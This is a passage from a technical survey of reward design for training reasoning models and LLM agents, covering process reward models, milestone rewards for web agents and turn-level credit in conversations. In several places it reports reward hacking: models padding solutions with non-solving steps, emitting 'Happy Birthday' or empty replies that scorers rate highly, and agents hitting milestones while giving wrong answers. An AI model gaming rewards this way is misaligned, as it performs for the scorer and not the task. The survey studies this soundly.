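With sums, the opening steps of this wrong solution become more likely, and adding more steps like them would raise the credit further. With the minimum, all the steps up to the mistake become less likely, and no amount of padding can help. The method matches the way people use these scorers to pick answers, where one bad step should sink a solution. To implement it, Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores and leave the rest of the training code unchanged:

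$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the −0.5 in the example gets almost all the weight, so the new scores add up to nearly the minimum.

With sums, training collapsed at step 25. The model learned to write introductory thinking and never solve the problem, and by step 80 its average score had dropped to about 30 percent, from 39.5 before training. Training with the minimum remained stable for over 200 steps. The figures below are average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, in percent:

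| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus final answers for a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Rewarding steps alone worked about as well as rewarding final answers alone, and models trained on step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent of the training steps. Combining the two rewards worked best for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though, 4.5 of the 5 points gained over final-answer rewards come from a single competition with 40 problems. The 3.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence because it is spread across four of the five sets. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

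Every run that used step scores alone had such a decline. In one of them it began at step 270, when the model started answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it rates each step using only the text up to that point, which doesn't show whether a solution will follow. Using the minimum step score may also have contributed, since an extra step can lower it but never raise it, which favours short answers. Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this decline.

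### Whether step labels are necessary in principle

Step labels cost more than outcome labels, so it matters how much they can save. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of n recorded attempts, each H steps long. They assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, but that the data contains only the totals. The learner searches a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions for the one whose sums best match the totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. The resulting error in judging how good a policy π is grows no faster than

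$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

apart from a term for the desired confidence. C(π) measures coverage. If coverage stays the same, doubling the length of the task takes at most eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. This growth is polynomial in the length. With exponential growth, a few extra steps could have the same effect.

Coverage describes whether the data contains the choices that a better policy would make. To measure it for a policy π, divide how often π takes each action in each state by how often the data shows it. The largest ratio is C(π). Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the recorded attempts choose at random, and the best policy always picks the first option. If the state is just the step number, the data shows each right choice half the time, so C(π) for the best policy is 2. But all 20 right choices appear together in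 only about one in a million attempts. Jia and colleagues proved that the learner needs good coverage only of individual choices, not of complete attempts.

Coverage fails when the data never includes a necessary action. It can also fail because a language model's state is all the text so far. This makes the last step of the best solution as rare in random data as the whole solution, and raises C(π) in the example from 2 to about a million. Coverage is much better if the attempts come from a model that already solves the task fairly often.

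Jia and colleagues also prove that progress under any policy can serve as an optimal step reward, whereas rewarding value can lead to a worse policy. The repeated fare rule example is consistent with this result.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate that when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, the number of attempts a learner needs grows as H⁴ with totals, compared with a known lower limit of H³ with step rewards. They then consider a task where an attempt gets 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise, so the outcome is the product of the step rewards. In the worst case, any method for this task needs on the order of 2^H attempts, even if C(π) is no higher than 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner needs at least 262,144 recorded attempts before its expected shortfall from the best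 policy can fall below one eighth.

Both theorems hold because a product loses information that a sum keeps. With a sum, an attempt with 12 right steps scores 12 and one with 13 scores 13, so comparing many attempts shows which choices add a point. With a product, both score 0, as does almost every other attempt in the data. Step labels would show the right choice at each step after a handful of attempts. Giving the whole reward at the last step turns the product into a sum, but the state then has to include the full history, so coverage fails and Jia and colleagues' guarantee becomes useless.

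A pass/fail check on a long solution is closer to the product. Training on only the final result can still work, because both theorems concern fixed data, while a model in training starts out much better than random and collects new attempts as it improves. The theorems also assume that the step labels come from the true reward, but a process reward model provides only an estimate.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a similar conclusion by tracking how much the outcome reveals about an early step. If each later step multiplies the difference between a good and a bad start by a factor η, the signal from step t shrinks as η^(H−t). With η = 0.85, about 4 percent of the signal is left after 20 steps. Emadi argues that Jia and colleagues' result doesn't apply to this setting because coverage worsens exponentially with length. Repeated attempts help less when their outcomes are correlated.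 With a correlation of 0.1, even a very large group provides no more information than ten independent attempts.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

Several methods from 2026 use a gate that withholds the reward for intermediate steps unless the final answer passes a check. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for visual evidence, multiplies a score for the quality of the search by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *StructReward* (2026), a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for format. A well-formatted right answer earns 0.35 if none of its steps match the reference and about 1.21 if they all do, so most of the reward for a right answer depends on the reasoning.

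Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, compared versions with and without a gate. In their mathematics problems, the last part often states the claim that the model must prove, so a model can copy the conclusion and pad it with invalid steps. A language-model judge scores the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the reward is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

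where p is the judge's score. Accuracy was 45.65 percent with this gate, 41.30 percent when wrong answers could earn some reward, and 39.13 percent with a plain weighted sum. The test set had only 46 problems, so these gaps amount to two or three problems. A more informative figure is that, without the gate, the judge gave 34.2 percent of wrong answers a reasoning score of 3 or more.

A gate still leaves no signal when every attempt fails. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first, if fewer than half of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the model gets a version with sub-questions leading up to the main one. A program checks each answer, and a sub-question counts only if all the earlier ones are also right. Together, the sub-questions are worth half of the reward. With three of them, a model that gets only the first two right earns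 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33, while one that gets only the third right earns nothing. The second stage returns to the original problems and rewards only right answers, giving more for a higher share of useful steps and less for errors, repetition and length.

| Training set and rewards | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math, final answer only | 55.80% | 56.79% | 6,936 |
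| DAPO-Math, first stage | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math, both stages | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math, final answer only | 53.58% | 59.73% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math, first stage | 62.36% | 61.92% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math, both stages | 64.79% | 66.47% | 5,994 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the sub-questions, which need no learned scorer during training. The gated reward for reasoning added 0.5 points on one training set and 2.4 on the other. It had a clearer effect on the writing. Answers got shorter, and language-model judges rated more of the steps as useful.

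*VeriGate* uses the opposite gate. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the trainer ignores the step scores and runs ordinary GRPO. It uses the step scores only when all attempts fail, giving each step the sum of the scores from that step onward, normalised within the group. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of problems in one set and 82.9 percent in a harder one. Agrawal and colleagues report that the method improved average accuracy by about 20 percent for this model and 12 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

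This design uses the scorer on the problems where it is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by raising all the scores in a group equally, because normalisation removes the increase. The proof doesn't cover padding a solution with extra steps. If scores are positive, an early step in a longer solution has a larger sum of scores after it, which creates an incentive to pad that PURE removes.

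### Step rewards in current training

The survey by Yang and colleagues found that most reasoning training still rewards only the final result. Process reward models are still used to pick answers, and methods that use step scores in training now usually limit when those scores count.

Trainers may also be able to get a step scorer without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that judge whether a solution is right and are rewarded only for the final verdict. The models also became better at locating the first wrong step, since checking the steps helps with the verdict. On agent trajectories, three models became 2.5 to 5.4 points more accurate at finding that step. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics, because an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, for example by omitting a necessary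 action, gathering too little evidence or exploring unproductively.

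## Rewards for milestones in long tasks

When a task takes dozens of turns, a trainer can reward milestones, such as finding the booking, instead of judging each step. A person or program has to write the milestones for every task, check them during each attempt and turn them into a reward.

### How a web agent's milestones become rewards

In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) automated this process for agents that operate websites. They first studied how agents fail on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites that include a shop, a forum and a code repository. Agents most often failed by getting stuck midway and repeating the same few actions, which accounted for 42 to 49 percent of failures, even for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

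In MiRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the milestones. It receives the task, a screenshot of the first page and a few worked examples, and divides the task into a fixed number of milestones, such as four. For a request to report the grand total of an invoice, it wrote: go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details, identify the total. After each step the agent takes during training, Gemini also marks which milestones are complete. The agent never receives the milestones, unlike agents that get subtasks from a separate planner.

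Four milestones would leave most steps without a reward, so the trainer fills in the steps between them. If milestone j is completed at step t_j and the next at step t_{j+1}, the progress at a step t between them is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}\right)$$

where K is the number of milestones. With four milestones, the first completed at step 2 and the second at step 6, progress is 0.25 at step 2, 0.375 at step 4 and 0.5 at step 6. After the second-to-last milestone, progress rises evenly until the attempt ends, so closing actions such as submitting a form still count.

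A second language model learns to predict this progress from the current page and the agent's past actions. The trainer then adds the change in predicted progress P to the ordinary reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

At the chosen weight of α = 0.3, a step that raises progress from 0.25 to 0.375 earns about 0.04. The progress model learns only from successful attempts of fewer than 15 steps, with no action repeated more than five times. Its predictions for an agent stuck in a loop are therefore guesses about situations unlike those in its training data.

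The formula resembles potential-based shaping but omits the discount factor, and Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. An earlier version of their paper, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), claimed that milestone rewards would not bias the agent against its real objective.

### Whether milestones predict success

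Before using the milestones for training, a developer would want to know that agents completing more of them also succeed more often. Wang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt completed a larger share of its milestones than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

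Suppose two successful attempts completed four and three milestones, and two failed ones completed three and two. Of the four pairs of a successful and a failed attempt, the successful one is ahead in three and tied in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. The measured AUROC was 0.84.

This figure comes from attempts by an agent already trained with MiRA. With the same milestones and checker, the AUROC was 0.79 for attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, and 0.91 for attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the attempts cover many tasks, some of the agreement may come from easy tasks, where agents tend to complete the milestones and succeed. Anyone training with group comparisons would need to know how well milestones separate successful from failed attempts at the same task, which these figures don't measure.

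Completing every milestone is a less reliable sign of success, since about 79 percent of the attempts that did so succeeded. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can meet the milestones without giving a correct final response, as the airline agent would if it changed the flight and then misquoted the fee. It was more common for an attempt to succeed without being marked as completing all four milestones. Only 60 percent of successful attempts were marked as completing them all, because an agent can take another valid route or the checker can miss a completed milestone.

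Using more milestones makes completing them all a more reliable sign that an attempt succeeded. With six milestones instead of three, the share of attempts completing every milestone that also succeeded at the task rose from 73 to 85 percent. But the share of successful attempts that completed every milestone fell from 61 to 56 percent.

### What training on milestones achieved

The test set was WebArena-Lite, a checked selection of 165 WebArena tasks. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, succeeded on 6.4 percent of them before training and 43.0 percent after all the stages of MiRA. Most of that increase came from imitating worked examples before any reinforcement learning:

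| Training of Gemma 3 12B | WebArena-Lite | All 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Then WebRL | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Then MiRA | 43.0% | 30.4% |

WebRL, an earlier method, rewards only the final result and creates new practice tasks from the agent's failures. MiRA also creates tasks from failures, and both methods started from the same model and had the same number of training phases. Comparing them therefore gives the fairest estimate of the gain from milestone rewards, which is six to eight percentage points. An ablation supports this estimate, because MiRA levelled off at about 35 percent without the progress model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage over WebRL was only 2.4 points, with a standard error of more than one point on each score.

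The weight on progress mattered a great deal. In shorter training runs, Wang and colleagues tried five values:

| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

At the two highest weights, the agent did worse than with no progress reward. The bold and cautious plans for the flight change suggest why. Suppose the task takes 12 steps with a milestone every three, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 percent, as in MiRA. Stopping after three milestones then earns more than trying to finish if the bold plan succeeds less than about 20 percent of the time at α = 0.3, 28 percent at 0.5 and 37 percent at 0.8. The web agent's success rate started at about 31 percent, so the highest weight would have favoured stopping early. Real tasks are less regular, but the calculation shows how discounting the final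 reward can make a seemingly modest weight too large.

Wang and colleagues describe the tasks in this sweep as a held-out validation set, but all five figures match whole numbers of successes out of 165, the size of the test set. If they used the test tasks to choose the weight, the final comparison somewhat overstates MiRA's advantage.

Milestones also helped the agent reach the end of a task. The share of tasks where it got stuck midway fell from about 33 percent after imitation to 21 percent after MiRA, but the share where it ended with a wrong answer rose to about 31 percent. Other trained agents shifted in the same direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in wrong answers to the large reward for successful endings and to a final judge that often checks only whether the agent reached the right page, not the details of its answer.

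They also point out that the progress reward gives no signal to an agent that can't reach even the first milestone, so MiRA needs a starting model that can already begin most tasks.

### Giving each turn its own advantage

Adding the rewards for individual turns into a single score for the attempt loses the information about which turn earned what. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding only the outcome, merging all rewards into one final score, and crediting each turn separately.

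Their multi-turn version of GRPO, MT-GRPO, compares the reward for turn k with the rewards other attempts earned at the same turn. This gives the turn an intermediate advantage A^I. The final result gives the attempt an outcome advantage A^O in the usual way. For an attempt with K turns, the advantage of turn k combines them:

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^{I}_{i,l} + \alpha^{K-k} A^{O}_i$$

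A turn therefore gets credit for its own reward, the rewards of later turns and the outcome. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for later events. The last turn gets only the outcome advantage.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question, each with one search and one answer. The searches in attempts 1 and 2 return a passage containing the answer and earn 1 point, but only attempt 1 answers correctly, which earns another point. With α = 1, the advantages are:

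| Attempt | Outcome only, both turns | Merged score, both turns | MT-GRPO, search | MT-GRPO, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good search, right answer | +1.73 | +1.51 | +2.73 | +1.73 |
| 2: good search, wrong answer | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| 3 and 4: bad search, wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.90 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

In attempt 2, the outcome-only reward discourages a good search, and the merged score encourages a wrong answer. MT-GRPO encourages the good search and discourages the wrong answer.

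Wei and colleagues tested the three choices on trivia questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, which had to search Wikipedia once and then answer. The agent answered 50.1 percent of questions correctly with MT-GRPO, 33.5 percent with the merged score and none with the outcome reward alone. With the outcome reward alone, the agent stopped calling the search tool and did worse than the untrained model, so the comparison with the merged score is more useful. The MT-GRPO and merged-score agents earned similar rewards for finding passages with the answer (0.39 and 0.37 out of 0.5), so most of the improvement came from better use of those passages, as we would expect from the second attempt in the example.

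MT-GRPO is practical only for very short tasks. To compare actions taken from the same situation, the trainer must sample a full group at every turn before the last. A task with K turns and groups of size G therefore requires G^(K−1) attempts. With groups of eight, a two-turn task needs eight attempts and a five-turn task needs 4,096. All attempts must also have the same number of turns.

PPO avoids this cost, because its value model estimates the expected reward at every point. In MT-PPO, the trainer places each turn's reward on the last token of that turn and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Wei and colleagues trained a search agent this way with up to four turns per question, using a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge each turn. The figures are averages over seven question sets:

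| Training | Exactly right answers | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, outcome only | 43.2% | 89.5% |
| PPO, merged score | 42.9% | not reported |
| MT-PPO | 44.7% | 99.9% |
| Each turn as a separate example, with turn rewards | 29.3% | not reported |

MT-PPO beat the outcome reward by 1.5 points, far less than the gap in the two-turn experiment. The gain was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several facts (42.4 against 38.2 percent). Some of the gain may come from formatting, since an answer the grader can't extract gets no credit. The clearer benefit was stability. MT-PPO kept improving during training, while results with the outcome or merged reward varied widely between runs and sometimes got worse with time.

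For the last row of the table, the trainer split each attempt into separate single-turn examples, so the turn rewards were no longer connected to the outcome. The agent often earned high rewards for its turns but low rewards for its answers.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reported earlier, in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, that intermediate rewards for retrieval had limited impact on search agents, while rewards for correct format improved results. Wei and colleagues class that study among those that merged intermediate and final rewards into one score per attempt. The merged-score row, which they copied from earlier published work, also shows no benefit over the outcome reward. A retrieval reward can therefore look useless because of how the trainer assigns it. It may also add little when the outcome reward already teaches the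 agent to search well, and MT-PPO's small gain is also consistent with this.

In another variant, *Turn-PPO* (2025), the value model estimates the value of whole turns. *Turn-PPO* argues that earlier turn-level methods, including MT-GRPO, often require manually tuning the weights on turn credit.

### How often to reward

More frequent rewards don't always help, at least in one small experiment. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games with built-in rewards for intermediate steps. They used PPO and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. The untrained model won 29 percent of games.

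| Reward setting | Steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| Medium | 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| Dense | 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

PPO improved with sparse rewards and improved more with the densest ones, but it made no net gain with medium-density rewards. For RLOO, the medium and densest settings worked equally well. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that trainers should match reward density to the algorithm.

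Six numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The table gives no repeated runs or error bars. If each figure came from 100 games, the random choice of games alone would give it a standard error of about five points, and random differences between training runs would add to that. Training on these games is also very sensitive to settings. In the same paper, a smaller model trained with PPO on a similar game won 78 percent of the time with one weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model, and 43 percent with a tenth of that weight. A weight that suits sparse rewards may not suit medium ones, so the dip at medium density could come from tuning rather than from reward density. The density setting also changes which events earn a reward, not just how often rewards arrive.

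Only one run suggests that PPO has a particular problem with medium-density rewards. The evidence that denser rewards can help is somewhat better, because three of the four comparisons with sparse rewards show gains of 17 to 20 points. A convincing test would repeat each setting several times and tune the algorithm separately for each.

Wang and Ammanabrolu also compared rewards on real programming tasks from a collection called SWE-Gym. Here the reward still came once, at the end, but it could give partial credit:

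| Reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.0% |
| 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22.0% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

Each unit test is a small milestone that a program can verify, and counting the tests separately gave the agent something to learn from when it couldn't yet fix a whole bug. However, the score for these tasks is the share of tests passed, so the third agent trained on the same measure used to evaluate it. An agent can pass many tests without completing the repair. The test set also had only 25 tasks. The weaker results with model-written tests suggest a risk in MiRA's approach, in which a language model both writes and checks the milestones, although web pages may be easier to check than code.

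### Inferring credit without naming milestones

Writing milestones requires a capable model and some knowledge of each task. Several methods instead identify which turns mattered by comparing attempts or by tracking how close the agent is to a known answer.

Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) in 2025. When several attempts at a task reach the same state, such as the same page of a shop, GiGPO compares the actions taken from there. If choosing one product usually leads to success and choosing another to failure, the first choice gets a higher advantage. The comparison requires no extra attempts, but it does require exact repeats, which are rare in tasks like customer conversations because two attempts rarely produce the same text.

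Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, removed the need for repeated states. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model as a scorer alongside the agent:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the outcome check sorts them into better and worse ones.
2. The trainer pairs better attempts with worse ones. The scorer learns to raise the probability of the actions in the better attempt, relative to the agent's own probabilities, by more than it does for the worse one.
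3. Each action a_t gets a step reward that compares the two models' probabilities for it:

$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{scorer}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a_t)}$$

4. The trainer normalises the step rewards over all steps in the group and the outcome rewards over all attempts. The sum of the two is the step's advantage.
5. The agent learns from these advantages, makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

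With β = 0.05, an action that is twice as likely under the scorer as under the agent gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. An action that is half as likely gets about −0.035. If the airline agent usually succeeds when it checks the fare rules and usually fails when it doesn't, the scorer learns to favour checking, even though nobody named it as a milestone.

The scorer learns only from comparisons between whole attempts, and many ways of dividing the credit fit those comparisons equally well, as with the step scores in RSPO. A harmless habit that happens to appear in successful attempts can earn credit until the agent has produced enough varied attempts for the scorer to distinguish it from the useful actions.

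On WebShop, the simulated shop, iStar raised RLOO's success rate from 77.4 to 86.5 percent. On a picture version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo mistakes, the rate rose from 86.3 to 91.7 percent. These figures average the best validation scores from three runs. In simulated social conversations, scores on a ten-point scale rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. These are relative gains of about 2 and 7 percent, not the 14 and 48 percent that Liu and colleagues report.

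In iStar's ablations, merging the rewards again scored lower. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3 percent on WebShop, compared with 89.1 percent when the trainer normalised them separately, in one run of each. On Sokoban, the game's own step rewards gave 87.5 percent, compared with 93.0 for iStar's learned rewards and 85.9 for the outcome reward alone. The game's rewards are mostly small penalties for each step, so this result provides little evidence about well-chosen milestones.

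Search tasks offer another source of credit, because the trainer knows the right answer. In *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how likely that answer is after each tool call, as the teacher does in TIPS. TRACE differs in rewarding the proportion of the remaining distance that a turn removes:

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Here d_k is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls, plus a small constant. Reducing this distance from 0.2 to 0.1 earns log 2, or 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. A reward based on the plain difference, as in TIPS, would be the same for both. TRACE also passes credit back over three turns, because a search may only list links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one.

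Tao and colleagues trained agents on synthetic questions and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires long searches through a fixed collection of documents. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 30.0 percent with GRPO, 32.4 percent with plain differences in log-probability, and 35.5 percent with the ratio. Passing credit back too strongly lowered accuracy to 28.9 percent. These were single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

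Since both teams included GRPO and GiGPO, their results can be set side by side. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Method | WebShop, 7B model | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B model | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| iStar, with RLOO | 86.5 | – | – |
| TRACE | – | 35.6 | 42.6 |

GiGPO scored higher than GRPO on the shopping task but lower on long searches, probably because shop pages recur across attempts while search histories soon diverge. iStar scored 2.4 points higher than GiGPO, but the spreads between runs were 2.8 and 3.9 points, so their ranking is uncertain.

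*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent propose which turns deserve credit. When its context fills up, the agent replaces the history with a summary that cites the turns where it found important evidence. The trainer matches similar turns across attempts and multiplies the outcome advantage of each cited turn by a weight. A turn cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones gets a larger boost, and a turn cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones can get a stronger penalty. The weight stays at 1 if the turn is cited in both kinds of attempt. These comparisons stop the agent from gaining credit by citing everything.

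Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training method on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. Yin and colleagues trained on 747 of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 83, so these scores can't be compared with TRACE's, and the 8.5-point lead amounts to about seven questions.

The methods also differ when every attempt in a group fails. Self-Credit multiplies an outcome advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group. TRACE still rewards turns that made the answer more likely. iStar's scorer still ranks the steps, but normalisation then gives its scores full strength with no successful attempt to check them against. TRACE, however, needs a short reference answer, and a flight change ends in a new database state and a conversation instead. A trainer would therefore need another measure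 of closeness to the goal. Checking milestones in the database is an obvious candidate.

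## Rewards for turns in conversations with users

The milestones for web tasks are designed for an agent that knows the goal from the start, but in a conversation the agent may have to find it out. Suppose an airline customer writes that she can't make Wednesday's flight and needs a later one. Thursday, Friday and Saturday all have seats, but only Friday suits her, and she hasn't said so. The agent should ask which day she wants, but the question changes nothing in the database, and her reply could take many forms. Other things that matter to her, such as a clear explanation of the fee, have no reliable automatic check.

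### Why a useful question can earn nothing

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an agent succeeds a third of the time if it picks a day at random and 90 percent of the time if it asks first. The trainer then adds a bonus b for changing the flight to any day within a time limit too short for a question. Guessing now earns an average of 0.33 + b, which is more than the 0.90 for asking once b exceeds 0.57. If the trainer credits each turn only with its own result, the agent learns to guess even without the bonus, because asking the question earns 0.

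Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, saw training collapse under such a rule. They built eight environments in which an agent talks to a simulated user, for example to book travel, guess what the user is thinking of, or complete τ-bench tasks. Clarifying questions earned no reward of their own. The published formula subtracts the group's average score for whole attempts from each turn's reward. A question therefore gets a negative advantage whenever any attempt in the group earns something, even if the question made that attempt succeed.

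Giving every turn in an attempt equal credit, as GRPO does, avoided the collapse. Qian and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring the attempt. One adds up the turn rewards r_j, and the other gives more weight to rewards that arrive early:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

| Credit for each turn | Score for the attempt | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
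| Equal | Early rewards count more | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Turn rewards rescaled to between 0.5 and 1 | Early rewards count more | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Discounted sum of rewards from that turn on | Early rewards count more | 0.490 | 0.554 |

The figures are average scores over all eight environments. Changing the attempt's score helped both models, while the more elaborate turn credits did no better than equal credit. On the τ-bench tasks, the discounted score raised the 4B model's success rate from 13 to 20 percent but lowered the 8B model's from 21 to 18 percent.

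The discounted score also favours speed, but it doesn't reward a wrong change. A mild discount can discourage idle questions while keeping the necessary one worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, one extra turn reduces the value of asking from 0.90 to 0.81, still far above the 0.33 for not asking. Asking stops being worthwhile only when γ falls below about 0.37.

### Scoring a turn by the conversation that follows

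Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. From the point after reply m, a simulated user and the agent continue the conversation several times, and the trainer averages the scores of the results:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[\,S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J\,\big]$$

S measures task success, N is the number of tokens, λ sets the penalty for length, and J is a judge model's score for engagement. To save compute, the simulation looks only a few turns ahead.

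In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One possible reply gives code that also removes common words, which the user didn't request, while another asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, and both replies had a task score of zero. When the reward was calculated by looking two or three turns ahead, it was much higher for the question, because the user's answers led to the right function.

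Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Accuracy on mathematics conversations was 11.0 percent for the original model, 12.5 percent when a prompt told it to ask questions, and 16.5 percent after DPO training. On coding, the pass rates were 9.3, 11.0 and 13.0 percent. The reported average improvement of 18.5 percent is a relative gain over the prompted model and amounts to only a few points per task. In an ablation on document writing, rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than immediate ones.

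On an unfamiliar test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent. But it also asked more questions when it didn't need to, and answered only 72 percent of clear questions directly, down from 90 percent.

### A critic that sees the hidden goal

A recorded conversation may not contain enough information to judge a turn. Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that if something relevant to the outcome is hidden, it can be impossible to tell from the text and the final result whether an action helped or hurt. For example, a question about the time of day may be essential or pointless, depending on a meeting the customer hasn't mentioned.

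Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, give this information to a critic, a model that scores turns during training. Their benchmark, ColBench, includes tasks in which the agent writes a Python function from a vague description. It can question a simulated colleague who sees the reference code, for up to ten rounds. The agent never sees that code, but the critic does. The critic scores a reply a of L tokens as

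$$A(o, a, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{critic}}(a_l \mid o, a_{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid o, a_{<l}, c)}$$

where o is the conversation so far, c is the hidden reference, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The critic learns from pairs of recorded attempts at the same task, by giving the turns of the better attempt a higher total. At each turn of a recorded conversation, the agent then proposes 16 replies. The trainer picks one from the critic's top half and one from the bottom half, and the agent learns from the pair through DPO. This stage needs no new conversations.

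| Llama 3.1 8B on the programming tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No training, no questions allowed | 6.9% |
| No training, conversation allowed | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, no division by reply length | 3.6% |

Training with a critic that lacked the hidden code gave worse results than DPO on whole attempts. The agent's replies also kept getting shorter without the division by length. The critic needs enough data, since SWEET-RL did worse than DPO with only 3,000 training samples. Zhou and colleagues also tried an untrained judge model with access to the reference code, but the length and format of replies often skewed its judgments.

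For a real customer, the trainer has no reference copy of what she wants. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, infer turn rewards from the final outcomes alone. Their method, ITPO, trains a scorer whose token scores, added up over a conversation, predict the outcome. Adding them up within turn k gives a turn score s_k. The normalised version then divides the final reward R among the turns:

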